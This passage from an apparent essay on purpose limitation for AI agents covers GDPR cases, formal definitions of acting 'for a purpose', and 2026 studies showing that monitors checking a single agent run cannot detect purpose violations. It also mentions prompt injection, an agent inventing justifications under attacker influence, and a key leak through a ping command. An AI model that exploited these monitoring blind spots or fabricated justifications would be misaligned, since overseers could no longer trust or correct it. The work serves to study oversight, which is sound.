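The journalist's larger refund (action 5) resembles one of the opinion's examples of obvious incompatibility, in which a retailer secretly gives Windows users larger discounts than Apple users. The fault is easier to identify under purpose limitation than under the mission, because purpose limitation concerns what the shop used the customer's occupation for. But the regulator must first discover that the occupation affected the refund.

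### A forgotten database and a mayor's email

*Digi* (C-77/21), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU in October 2022, shows how a court applies the compatibility test. After a server fault in 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It then forgot to delete the copy, and kept it for almost eighteen months. In September 2019, an ethical hacker gained access to data on about 322,000 people and told the company. Digi reported the breach, and the Hungarian data protection authority fined it 100 million forints.

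The Court held that purpose limitation does not forbid a test database if the new use is compatible with the original purpose, which requires a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the two. Digi had collected the data to perform its contracts with subscribers, and errors in its customer database could disrupt the promised service. The Court saw a link between fixing those errors and performing the contracts, but left the final assessment to the Hungarian court.

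Digi did worse under storage limitation, a separate rule against keeping identifiable data for longer than its purpose requires. The Court held that it forbids keeping such a database after the testing and repairs are finished. Deciding whether testing was compatible with Digi's contracts took some interpretation, but once the testing purpose was clear, it was easier to see that Digi should have deleted the copy when the tests ended. A mission can set similar limits. For example, the shop could end the agent's access to a customer's record when the complaint is closed.

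In May 2019, the Belgian data protection authority fined a local mayor €2,000 for using people's email addresses for a purpose incompatible with the original one. People involved in a planning matter had exchanged emails with the mayor through their architect. The day before the October 2018 local elections, the mayor used the reply function to send them a campaign message, and they complained.

The shop's agent would be doing something similar if it answered a complaint about a broken chair with an advertisement. The authority did not need a carefully drafted purpose for the original emails because it was obvious why the complainants had contacted the mayor, so this was a core case in Hart's terms.

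In each case, the authority acted only after someone outside the organisation had noticed a problem. The people the mayor wrote to could see the campaign message themselves, but Digi's customers had no way of knowing about the forgotten database.

### Agents and the incentive to declare broad purposes

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on AI agents in January 2026. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* identifies a risk that organisations will set purposes too broadly in order to cover everything an agent might do. They have an incentive to do this because a narrow purpose may leave out a useful step that nobody foresaw.

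Even so, the ICO says organisations must have a clear purpose for the information an agent uses and must communicate it, including for information they collect while the agent is running. It recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of processing involved in developing and using an agent. The shop might therefore list deciding refunds and testing a new version of its agent as separate purposes for using complaint records. A single purpose of "improving customer service" would hide the difference between them.

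Agents can also change how an organisation uses data without anyone deciding that they should. The ICO warns that more capable agents may seek out new personal information or reuse information that the organisation collected for another purpose. Even if the stated purpose involves no sensitive data, an agent may infer some and act on it. The shop's agent might guess from an order for a raised toilet seat that a customer is disabled, and then let this affect its decision on a refund. The organisation remains responsible, and the ICO expects it to assess such possibilities beforehand.

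The ICO's practical advice is mostly about access. Organisations should choose an agent's tools and databases carefully, and should not give it information just because it might be useful later. They can also require the agent to ask a person before it opens certain records. The ICO compares this approach with least privilege, the security practice of giving each user or program only the access it needs. Some of the organisations and experts it consulted objected that agents with too little data and too few tools would be much less useful. Others preferred to start with narrow access and widen it once the agent had proved reliable.

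If the shop follows this advice, its agent can't misuse the records it is unable to open. It could still misuse records it needs for its work, such as old complaints (action 3).

The ICO plans to set out its expectations for agents more fully in a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. It is unsure whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and suggests they may need to use other agents as supervisors.

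The EU is considering a limited change to purpose limitation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The GDPR already treats further use of data for scientific or historical research, statistics or archiving in the public interest as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. A June 2026 draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would state explicitly that organisations need not apply the Article 6(4) test to these uses. The basic rule would remain, so the shop would still have to justify its advertisement and its dealings with the courier.

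The effect of the change will depend on what counts as scientific research. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the EU's data protection authorities support a single definition but want it to be more precise. If the definition is loose, the shop could train a new agent on old complaints, call the work research and so avoid the compatibility test.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament is due to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the two sides will then negotiate. The existing rule remains in force in the meantime.

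### What enforcement after the event can achieve

Data protection law holds organisations to their declared purposes mainly by making them prepare evidence that can later be used against them. They must tell people why they are collecting data, and most must also keep written records of their purposes. They must be able to show that they complied if a regulator asks. A serious breach of purpose limitation can lead to an order to stop the processing and a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

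An organisation must assess the impact of high-risk processing before it begins, and must consult the regulator if it cannot reduce the risk. These checks cover the plan for a system rather than each act the system performs, so no official approves an email before a shop sends it. Software can sometimes intervene before an individual act, for example by using purpose labels attached to database records, but the law does not generally require such labels.

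These arrangements weaken the argument against enforceability. P1 requires a procedure for telling violation from compliance, and regulators have one, although it relies on judgement and courts can overturn the result. Under P3, an action does not reveal the reasons that determine its purpose, but an organisation with a duty to demonstrate compliance must explain those reasons. If the shop cannot explain why it gave the journalist more than other customers with the same broken chair, that counts against it.

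The conclusion that nobody can enforce a mission statement as written is therefore too strong if enforcement includes later sanctions. A defender of the argument could reply that regulators enforce a purpose they reconstruct from context, which may differ from the written one. This fairly describes the Working Party's substantive assessment, but following the wording alone would reward organisations for drafting broad purposes.

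Sanctions can't undo a disclosure, and they depend on somebody discovering the breach. An agent that handles thousands of complaints can repeat an error many times before anyone notices. Regulators may also disagree about what counts as a breach. The Working Party found that, under the 1995 directive, some countries judged compatibility by people's reasonable expectations and others by balancing interests or by broader ideas of fairness. The GDPR's common list of factors should reduce these differences, but people still have to decide how much weight to give each factor.

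Purpose limitation also covers only personal data. If the shop's agent orders 500 chairs that nobody wants, it has exceeded its mission, but a data protection authority has no grounds to intervene.

A shop that wants a monitor to catch its agent's mistakes has a reason to write a narrow mission statement, because the shop suffers the consequences when the agent does something useless or harmful. If customers or regulators can also hold the shop to that mission, it has a reason to write a broad one, as company lawyers did after *Ashbury*. Data protection law limits this by prohibiting purposes that are too vague, but no comparable rule applies to the parts of a mission that don't involve personal data.

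## When an action counts as being for a purpose

A regulator decides case by case whether an organisation used data for the purpose it declared. Computer scientists have tried to define "for a purpose" precisely enough for software to make that decision. Their work bears on premise P3, under which purpose is a matter of reasons and those reasons stay hidden, though either claim could be wrong.

### Purpose labels

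The simplest method attaches purposes to data as labels. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) arranges a company's purposes in a tree, with "general purpose" at the root and administration, purchase, shipping and marketing below it. Marketing divides into direct and third-party marketing. Each piece of data is labeled with allowed and prohibited purposes, and each request for data has one stated purpose.

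The database grants a request if the request's purpose is allowed and not prohibited. Allowing a purpose also allows every purpose beneath it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits every purpose beneath or above it, since a broader purpose could include the forbidden one. For example, if a customer's address is labeled "general purpose, but not third-party marketing", the database will release it for shipping or direct marketing, but not for plain "marketing".

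Comparing labels is quick, but someone must decide which label a request should get. In the 2004 design, users state their purpose by adding a phrase such as "for marketing" to the query, and Byun and colleagues concede that this requires complete trust in the users. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) describes a system that checks the stated purpose against the user's role and conditions such as the user's current duties or the time of day. This check stops a shipping clerk from requesting addresses for marketing, but the clerk can still look up a former partner's address by giving shipping as the purpose.

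The shop's agent could pass the same checks by labelling everything it does "order support", including the journalist's refund (action 5). *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes systems that apply purpose labels across whole company data warehouses by automatically generating a restricted view of the data for each declared purpose. The survey argues that the same rules should bind the database queries agents write themselves. Restricted views limit the data available under each declared purpose, but they don't check whether the declaration is true.

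### Purpose as part of a plan

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes a test for whether an action is for its declared purpose. An action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for satisfying that purpose as well as possible.

Their main example is a physician who works at a hospital and owns a private practice with a new technique for analysing X-rays. The physician X-rays a hospital patient and sends the record to the practice. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows the disclosure if it is for treatment, but the referral also earns the physician money.

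For an action to count as being for a purpose, Tschantz and colleagues require only that it not be redundant. An action is redundant if removing it from the sequence, and changing nothing else, would leave the purpose equally well satisfied. If the X-ray already shows what is wrong and a second opinion would add nothing, sending the record is redundant. The action doesn't have to succeed, because the physician may have sent the record for diagnosis even if the practice's analysis finds nothing. It doesn't have to be necessary either. If either an MRI scan or the practice's analysis would produce a diagnosis, neither is necessary, yet whichever one the physician chooses is for diagnosis.

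To make the idea of a plan exact, they use a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with uncertain results. It has five parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in, such as "the X-ray is unclear"
- a set of actions
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action
- a reward function *r*, which gives a number for each action in each state
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

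The reward function represents the purpose. If the purpose is treatment, *r*(*s*, *a*) measures how much taking action *a* in state *s* contributes to treatment. Changing the purpose to profit changes only the rewards, not the states or probabilities.

A strategy specifies one action for every state. Its value is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward *i* steps away multiplied by γ to the power *i*. An optimal strategy achieves the highest possible value from every state. Let *V*(*s*) be that highest value, and let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards:

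*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (the average of *V* over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities)

An action is optimal in state *s* if *Q*(*s*, *a*) equals *V*(*s*).

Optimality alone does not exclude pointless actions that carry no penalty, such as sending the record again after the case is closed. The model therefore includes an action called Stop, which has zero reward and ends the plan. If two optimal strategies differ only in that one stops sooner, the longer one is redundant. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) prove in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* that an optimal strategy contains no redundant actions if *Q*(*s*, *a*) is above zero for every action it takes other than Stop.

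### The physician's X-rays

In the worked example, the X-ray is clear enough for a diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise the physician needs the practice's analysis, which succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12 and nothing else earns a reward. The best plan for treatment is to take the X-ray, diagnose at once if it is clear, and send the record only if it is unclear.

Sending a clear X-ray delays the diagnosis by one step. The paper does not fix a discount factor, but at 0.9, a diagnosis straight after the X-ray is worth 12 × 0.9 = 10.8, and one made a step later is worth 9.72. No optimal plan for treatment includes sending a clear X-ray, so an auditor who finds a clear X-ray followed by a referral can conclude that the physician broke the rule.

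If the X-ray was unclear, the referral fits both a plan for treatment and a plan for profit, in which each referral is worth 9 and a diagnosis is worth nothing. This gives the physician what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability". Under their rewards, a physician interested only in profit would also refer patients with clear X-rays, which contradicts their claim that the whole treatment strategy would be optimal for profit too. An observer could probably tell the two physicians apart from the records of a hundred patients, but not from one unclear X-ray.

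### The courier's phone number

The same method can assess whether giving the courier the customer's number (action 4) is for the purpose of resolving the problem. The numbers here are invented. Suppose getting the broken chair back is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.95, and the shop makes only one attempt. The courier finds the customer at home 90% of the time with a number to phone ahead, and 60% of the time without one.

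Booking a collection without sharing the number is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Sharing the number takes an extra step, so sharing and then booking is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55. Sharing is part of the best plan, so it counts as being for the purpose, even if the customer turns out not to be at home.

Now suppose the agent can email a return label instead, and 90% of customers would use it. The label alone is worth 9. Also sharing the number is redundant, because the chair would come back just as often, and one step sooner, if the agent didn't share it.

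| Invented situation | Best value without sharing | Best value with sharing | Is sharing for the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No return label is available | 6 | 8.55 | Yes |
| The agent can email a label in one step | 9 | 8.55 | No |
| Emailing a label takes two steps | 8.55 | 8.55 | Yes |
| The chair is already back | 0 | 0 | No |

The two methods in the third row tie because the reward function measures only the return of the chair. Both count as being for the purpose, like the MRI scan and the practice's analysis, even though only one of the methods discloses a phone number. A shop that wanted the label to score higher could subtract from the reward for each disclosure. It could also adopt a separate rule of minimal disclosure, forbidding the agent to reveal more than the task needs.

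Much the same reasoning applies to reading old complaints before deciding on a refund (action 3). Reading them is for the purpose if they might reveal a recurring fault that would change what the agent offers, even if they turn out to contain nothing useful. The lookup is redundant if the agent would pay the same refund whatever it read.

### "Only for" and "not for"

Some rules, such as HIPAA's, allow information to be used only for listed purposes. Others forbid one purpose without restricting the rest. Yahoo, for example, promised not to use the content of people's emails for marketing. A mission statement used as a limit is the first kind of rule, because it allows an agent to act only for the stated mission.

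To check an "only for treatment" rule, an auditor compares the log of a physician's actions with everything that someone planning for treatment might have done. If the log matches none of it, the physician broke the rule. If it matches, the audit is inconclusive, because a different purpose could have produced the same log. To check a "not for profit" rule, the auditor compares the log with everything that someone planning for profit might have done. A mismatch proves that the physician complied, and a match is inconclusive.

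Tschantz and colleagues wrote an algorithm, AUDIT, to make the comparison. Given a model and a log, it first checks that the logged events are possible in the model. It then calculates *V* for every state and checks each logged action. It reports a mismatch if an action's *Q* is lower than *V*, or if an action other than Stop has a *Q* of zero or less. They proved that, for any finite model, the algorithm correctly decides whether someone planning for the purpose could have produced the log. The version they programmed estimates *V* and allows for the error, so it can miss a mismatch but never reports a false one.

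The calculation takes much longer as the model grows. In one of their models, a physician can read patients' records, study medical literature or treat whoever comes in. With two patients on file, the model has 64 states, and a single audit took up to 27 seconds on a small laptop. With three patients it has 625 states, and an audit took up to 70 minutes. Modern hardware would be faster, but a model of a shop would have to cover far more than three customers.

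### What people mean by "purpose"

Tschantz and colleagues also tested whether their definition matches ordinary usage by showing stories to people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They kept 187 of 207 responses after excluding participants who had misread the stories. In each story, a hospital's policy allows sharing a patient's record with an outside specialist only to treat that patient, and a case worker shares a record. The stories differ in whether the case worker's only goal was to treat the patient or to cut costs, and in whether the specialist's treatment succeeded.

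| Case worker's goal | Treatment | Said the case worker obeyed the policy | Said the case worker did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the patient | Succeeded | 97% | 2% |
| Treating the patient | Failed | 95% | 4% |
| Cutting costs | Succeeded | 24% | 71% |
| Cutting costs | Failed | 17% | 79% |

Changing the goal shifted the share of participants who judged the action compliant by more than 70 percentage points, while changing the outcome shifted it by at most 7. This is good evidence for P3's claim that purpose is a matter of reasons. The rival view is that purpose depends only on what an action tends to bring about. If that were right, the case worker who wanted to cut costs would have complied, since consulting a specialist tends to help patients. Most participants disagreed, but a sizeable minority judged that the case worker had complied, so people do not all use "for a purpose" the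 same way.

The stories stated the case worker's plan explicitly, and the researchers accept that this may have prompted people to think in terms of plans. The survey also tested a looser idea than the formal definition. No story featured someone who honestly aimed at treatment but planned badly, so the results do not show that people expect the plan to be optimal.

### Using information for a purpose

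With the journalist's refund (action 5), the shop objects to the agent's use of a fact, the customer's occupation. The agent may have a good reason to open the customer's record, and will see the occupation there even if it doesn't need to know it. Tschantz, Datta and Wing extended their definition to cover such cases in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013).

Tschantz and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent does not see the state of the world directly. It receives observations and updates its beliefs, which are probabilities for each possible state. An agent ignores a piece of information if it treats observations that differ only in that information as the same; otherwise, it uses the information. The auditor therefore merges all observations that differ only in the forbidden information and works out the best plan for an agent that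 cannot tell them apart. The researchers call this method simulated ignorance.

Their example is an advertising network that has promised not to use gender for marketing and has three advertisements to choose from. The first scores 9 with women and 3 with men, the second scores 7 with everyone, and the third scores 3 with women and 9 with men. A network that looks up each visitor's gender can score 9 every time. If it ignores gender, and half its visitors are women, the first and third advertisements average 6, so its best choice is to show everyone the second. A network that shows a visitor the first advertisement therefore fails the audit.

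To check the refund, the auditor would treat "journalist" the same as every other occupation. If £80 is then the best refund for the broken chair, a refund of £120 fails the check.

The paper defines compliance in two ways. The cognitive definition requires the agent to choose its plan by optimising the merged model, while the behaviourist definition requires only that its actions match some optimal plan for that model. An auditor who sees only behaviour can check only the behaviourist definition, which leaves a loophole when options are equally good. If the second advertisement had two equally good versions, the network could show one to women and the other to men, and each choice would pass. Similarly, if the shop's model rates refunds of £80 and £120 as equally good, the agent could give journalists £120 and everyone else £80 without failing an audit of any single refund.

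Tschantz and colleagues reply that choosing between equally good options cannot advance the restricted purpose, so the information must be used for some other purpose. This reply would not satisfy a customer who received £80. They also suggest comparing how the network treats men and women, but that comparison requires more than one run.

The behaviourist definition also conflicts with the survey. Under that definition, a case worker who shared a patient's record to cut costs followed the policy if sharing it was the best thing for the patient, but more than 70% of participants thought the case worker had broken the policy. The definition is adequate for a shop that cares only whether each customer gets the right refund, but a shop deciding whether to trust its agent with the next case needs to know how the agent made its earlier choices.

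### Hidden plans and mixed purposes

The most obvious objection to the planning definition is that an auditor can see what someone did but not the plan behind it. Tschantz and colleagues largely accept this, and consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with an "only for" rule in any realistic case. They reply that people who pass the audit are at worst doing the right things for the wrong reasons. A hospital can also remove the temptation by banning referrals to a physician's own practice or by requiring a second opinion. The shop could similarly avoid rewarding its agent for sales and keep customers' occupations out of the records the agent reads.

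P3 is therefore partly right. Purpose seems to depend on reasons, but an action can show that it was done for the wrong reasons if no good plan for the declared purpose would have included it. We can't tell the reasons from the action when it would make sense for both a permitted purpose and a forbidden one.

A second objection is that one action can serve two purposes. An agent that emails a discount to the owner of a broken chair may be both apologising and selling. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, answer this objection for cases where someone considers the purposes one after the other. They imagine that Yahoo renames its games site to make the site easier to market, then tells its users about the new name, including children it has promised not to contact for marketing. On their account, Yahoo kept its promise because,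 once it had decided on the name, it told users as customer service.

Tschantz and colleagues have no full answer for purposes that someone weighs together. For example, a traveller from Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. Driving is cheaper, but the traveller can attend both events only by flying to both. The conference could refuse to pay for the Washington flight, because without the meeting the traveller would have driven. The employer could refuse too, because that flight doesn't help the traveller get to New York. If each flight instead counts as being for both purposes, the conference ought to help pay for the flight to New York, which seems wrong. Tschantz and colleagues suspect that people don't add purposes together in this way, and that the traveller flies to Washington for the lecture, subject to the constraint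 of not missing the meeting.

The shop could treat sales as a constraint in the same way. Its agent would plan only how to resolve the customer's problem, and the shop would limit the cost of a remedy. The agent could then offer a discount only if it helped resolve the problem.

### Imperfect planners and the reward function

Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that their definition holds people to too high a standard, because people do not find optimal plans. Under an "only for" rule, an honest physician who plans badly looks like a violator. They see some benefit in this false alarm, since it shows where the physician's planning could improve. Under a "not for" rule, the audit can miss someone who pursues the forbidden purpose incompetently, so they suggest closer scrutiny of any behaviour that fits no allowed purpose and advances the forbidden one to some degree.

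An agent built on a language model has the same problem, since it does not solve a Markov decision process when it chooses a tool call. It may open a record that it turns out not to need, or book a courier when a label would have been quicker. Under a strict audit, each of these would count as a departure from the mission. The auditor could instead flag only actions that fall well short of the best available, but someone would have to set the threshold.

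Someone must also write the reward function and describe how each action changes the world. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that software could learn such models by observing many agents, or that an auditor could require the organisation to hand over the model it used and then check whether its actions fit. Either method could help describe the effects of actions, but neither settles the reward values. The shop's mission leaves open how much a quick refund is worth compared with a replacement chair, and whether a closed ticket is worth anything. The shop would have to answer these questions in numbers before any audit could begin.

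It may be more practical to do this work once, in advance, and turn the result into an ordinary rule. Tschantz and colleagues used their model of the physician's reading to work out when opening a patient's record is for treatment. If the chance that a given patient will be the next one the physician sees is 1 in 10,000, reading that patient's record counts as being for treatment only if it would improve treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would, compared with about 97 times if the chance is 1 in 100. A large hospital could therefore tell physicians not to open a record unless they have reason to expect the patient.

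In their 2011 report, Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the proper role of purpose may be to guide the writing of internal rules, which an organisation then enforces. After working through the courier example, the shop could forbid its agent to share a phone number whenever a return label would be enough. A monitor would then only have to check whether a label was available.

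## What a monitor can enforce while an agent runs

A monitor needs only the record of one order to check whether a return label was available. P3 implies that no monitor can check purpose itself this way, because an action does not show the reasons behind it. Whether that is true depends on whether the monitor sees a single tool call, a whole run (everything the agent reads and does on one task), or many runs that it can compare.

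### What one run can reveal

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. The monitor can base its decision on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or would have done with different inputs.

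Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that some bad thing, dangerous or not, never happens. Whether a run breaks the rule depends only on that run. Any violation shows after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block every attempt to send. But the monitor's designer must identify every way to send a message, including obscure ones such as the ping command that leaked keys from Claude Code. The shop's £200 limit on refunds is also a safety property.

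The part of a mission that says what an agent must do is harder to enforce. Schneider considers a seller who owes a service to a customer who has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else, but cannot make the seller deliver. A monitor can also stop the shop's agent from closing a ticket before it has offered a remedy, but if the agent does nothing, there is no step to block. A rule that no complaint may wait more than 48 hours would make the failure detectable, but the monitor still couldn't prevent it, because it cannot stop time from passing. Monitors that can insert steps as well as block them can enforce somewhat more, but they too observe only one run.

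*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that several published guardrails examine only the pending tool call and ignore the run's history, so they could not enforce even Schneider's rule about files. Keeping the history need not be slow. In tests reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a monitor that tracked consequences as they built up detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. It typically added 24 milliseconds per check and made no extra calls to a language model.

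### Rules about sets of runs

Some rules cannot be checked one run at a time. Suppose a company promises that its average response time over all runs will be under a second. One slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast, so nobody can tell from that run alone whether the company has kept its promise. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such rules their name. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of runs, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the system's possible runs together.

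The best-known hyperproperty in computer security is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that secret inputs not affect what ordinary users observe. Two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets violate it if their public outputs differ. One run is not enough to detect a violation, because it does not show what the output would have been with a different secret.

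Clarkson and Schneider use the term 2-safety for rules whose violation can always be shown with a pair of finite runs. They also describe how to check such rules by running two copies of the system side by side and treating them as one larger system. The rule then becomes an ordinary safety property of that larger system.

### The purpose condition

*Local Allow, Global Deny* applies this idea to an agent's purpose. In its main example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy. The calendar also shows why the user is busy. Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Each offer looks fine on its own because both slots are free in both cases, but the choice of slot depends on why the user is busy, and the purpose did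 not authorise that dependence.

Formally, a set of runs *S* respects the purpose if the following holds for every two runs *t* and *t*′ in *S*:

If low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then *α*(obs(*t*)) = *α*(obs(*t*′)).

The same condition fits the journalist's refund (action 5).

| Term | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| low(*t*) | The declared purpose and other inputs that are not sensitive | The mission and the complaint about a broken chair |
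| hi(*t*) | The sensitive context that the agent may read | The customer's record |
| *D*(hi(*t*)) | The part of that context that the purpose authorises the agent to use | Purchases and earlier faults, but not occupation |
| obs(*t*) | What the agent sends out | The refund call and an email |
| *α*(obs(*t*)) | The features of the output that matter to the policy | The amount refunded |

If two runs have the same request and match on everything the purpose allows the agent to consider, their results must also match in every way that matters.

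Suppose a plumber and a journalist bought the same chair at the same price, and the same leg broke on both chairs. The agent refunds £80 to the plumber and £120 to the journalist. Each refund is under the £200 limit and helps a customer with an order. The two runs match on everything the agent may consider but end in different refunds, so together they violate the condition.

Someone has to choose *D* and *α*, and the researchers accept that this can take substantial human judgement in realistic work. The shop's mission does not specify whether ten years of loyal custom justifies a larger refund, so the shop has to decide that itself and then use the formula to make its decision precise. If it includes loyalty in *D*, paying a long-standing customer more is not a violation. If it includes an email's tone in *α*, a warmer apology to the journalist is a violation too.

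### Why a one-run monitor misses the violation

The condition compares two runs at a time. If an agent could only ever produce one run, the journalist's £120 refund, that run could only be compared with itself. The refund amounts would match, so the condition would hold. It would also hold for an agent limited to any other single run, whatever happened in it.

A monitor that never raises a false alarm must let every run through, because each one is compliant when taken alone, so it detects no violations. This is the paper's central theorem, and it applies however intelligent the monitor is, so a better language model would not help.

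The theorem defines a false alarm very strictly. The £120 refund might have come from an agent that pays everyone £120 for this chair, which the condition allows, so blocking it would count as a false alarm. This holds even if the agent had written "this customer is a journalist, so I will be generous", because an agent could write the same note and pay the same amount every time. A shop has no reason to be so strict and would want a member of staff to see that note, but it should not rely on agents to write such notes. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AttriGuard* that an agent under an attacker's influence can invent a justification for what it did.

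The theorem also assumes that the agent has some discretion. If the shop fixes the refund for a broken leg at £80, the customer's occupation can't affect the amount, and a monitor can check each refund against the price list. The paper makes the general point that a one-run monitor is sufficient if the one-run rules already prevent unauthorised facts from changing the output. The planning definition of purpose avoids the problem in a similar way, because its model supplies a best refund to compare with. A complete price list would remove much of the discretion that a mission statement is meant to give.

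Language models add a further difficulty because their outputs vary by chance, so two plumbers might get different refunds for the same chair. The condition must therefore be that, given the authorised facts, the refund is statistically independent of the customer's occupation. A single £120 refund could come from an agent that picks £80 or £120 at random for everybody, or from one that pays £120 only to journalists. Comparing many runs helps distinguish the two, but never with certainty, because a compliant agent and a slightly biased one can produce the same finite sample.

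### Nine judges shown one step, then two runs

The researchers tested the scheduling example on nine language models acting as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote ten versions of the scenario and ran each three times, for 30 trials per judge. The judges first had to approve or block individual steps, and later saw both runs together.

| What the judge saw | Trials out of 30 in which it objected |
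|---|---|
| The violating pair, one step at a time | 0 for eight judges, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| A harmless pair, one step at a time | 0 for seven judges, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| An obvious violation, one step at a time | 30 for all nine judges |
| The violating pair, both runs together | 30 for eight judges, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

All nine judges blocked the obvious violation, in which an injected instruction made the agent forward information to an outsider, so they were not simply lenient. Kimi-K2.6's three objections to the violating pair probably reflect general caution, because it also objected once to the harmless pair. Llama-4-Maverick's result of 17 shows that a judge can miss the violation even when it has all the evidence.

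These results illustrate the theorem well, but they are weaker evidence of how a paired judge would perform in practice. There were only ten scenarios, and repeating each one tested the judges' consistency without adding new cases. The published counts also omit how often a judge objected to a harmless pair when it saw both runs together, which a shop would need to know before letting a paired judge hold up refunds.

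### What one-run monitors can still enforce

The theorem covers only one kind of violation. The paper classifies staying within the user's task as a one-run property, because a violation is a step outside the task. A monitor therefore does not need a second run to block the advertisement (action 2). It needs information about the task and a way to recognise an advertisement, which may be difficult, but the theorem does not rule it out. Keeping disclosures within a person's consent is also a one-run property.

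To enforce even these properties, a monitor needs the right information, as the paper's experiment with a live calendar agent shows. The user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but together they could exceed the limit. The agent, built on the open-weight model Qwen3-30B, did the task 60 times under each of three conditions.

The agent exceeded the disclosure limit in 22 runs (37%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 49%) when it had no guard. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 runs. That reduction of 3.3 percentage points could be due to chance (the interval runs from a 13.4-point increase to a 19.8-point reduction). With a guard that kept a running total of what the agent had disclosed, there were no violations, a rate 33.3 points lower than with the purpose guard (interval 21.1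 to 45.9). The running-total guard also blocked nothing in two sets of 60 harmless runs, though its false positive rate in each set could still be as high as 4.9%.

In this experiment, comparing each action with the stated purpose achieved almost nothing, although most people would probably expect a mission statement to limit an agent this way. Keeping a simple total solved the problem. However, the experiment used one artificial task, and an agent built on a different model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit.

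The researchers also surveyed six published guardrails and estimated from their designs which of eight kinds of violation each could detect. The most capable covered seven, though it could catch one of those only by also blocking some harmless actions. None compared separate runs, so all six would miss the kind of violation in the refund example. These estimates are upper limits, because the researchers did not run the guardrails.

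### Comparing runs

The second half of P3 is therefore true of a single run but not of a collection of runs. According to the paper, anyone who wants to detect the remaining violations must accept false alarms, audit the agent offline, or compare runs while the agent works.

A shop willing to accept false alarms could hold every refund for review once the agent has seen the customer's occupation. This rule is stricter than necessary, and Schneider observed the same of monitors meant to prevent information flow. If every customer record includes an occupation, staff would have to review nearly every refund.

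The shop could compare runs while the agent works by processing each complaint a second time with the occupation removed, and holding the refund if the two amounts differ. A system built by He and colleagues uses a similar comparison to catch instructions that attackers hide in outside content. Before a tool call goes ahead, the system reruns the agent with that content's influence weakened, and blocks the call if the agent no longer makes it. This roughly doubles the agent's token use and reduces its usefulness on ordinary tasks by about 3%. The system looks for hidden commands rather than misused facts, but comparing runs should have similar drawbacks for the shop.

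An offline audit does not delay customers. The researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling agent, keeping the free and busy times fixed and changing only the hidden reason for an appointment. They also checked that the agent usually did share availability, so that refusing to answer could not pass for compliance. They found no leak in 80 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%. The same model resisted an injected instruction in all ten runs of another test and stayed within a narrow consent in all ten runs of a third, but with only ten runs per test, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. By the same calculation, a shop would need about 3,000 runs without a violation to lower the upper limit to 0.1%.

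An early analysis of the scheduling audit reported a statistically significant leak. When the researchers read the raw outputs, they found that the agent had offered the same times in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to appear more often in one condition, so in the formula's terms they had measured the wrong *α*. They also stress that the good result came from the model's behaviour, not a monitor, so it may not carry over to the next model.

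### Separating influence from chance

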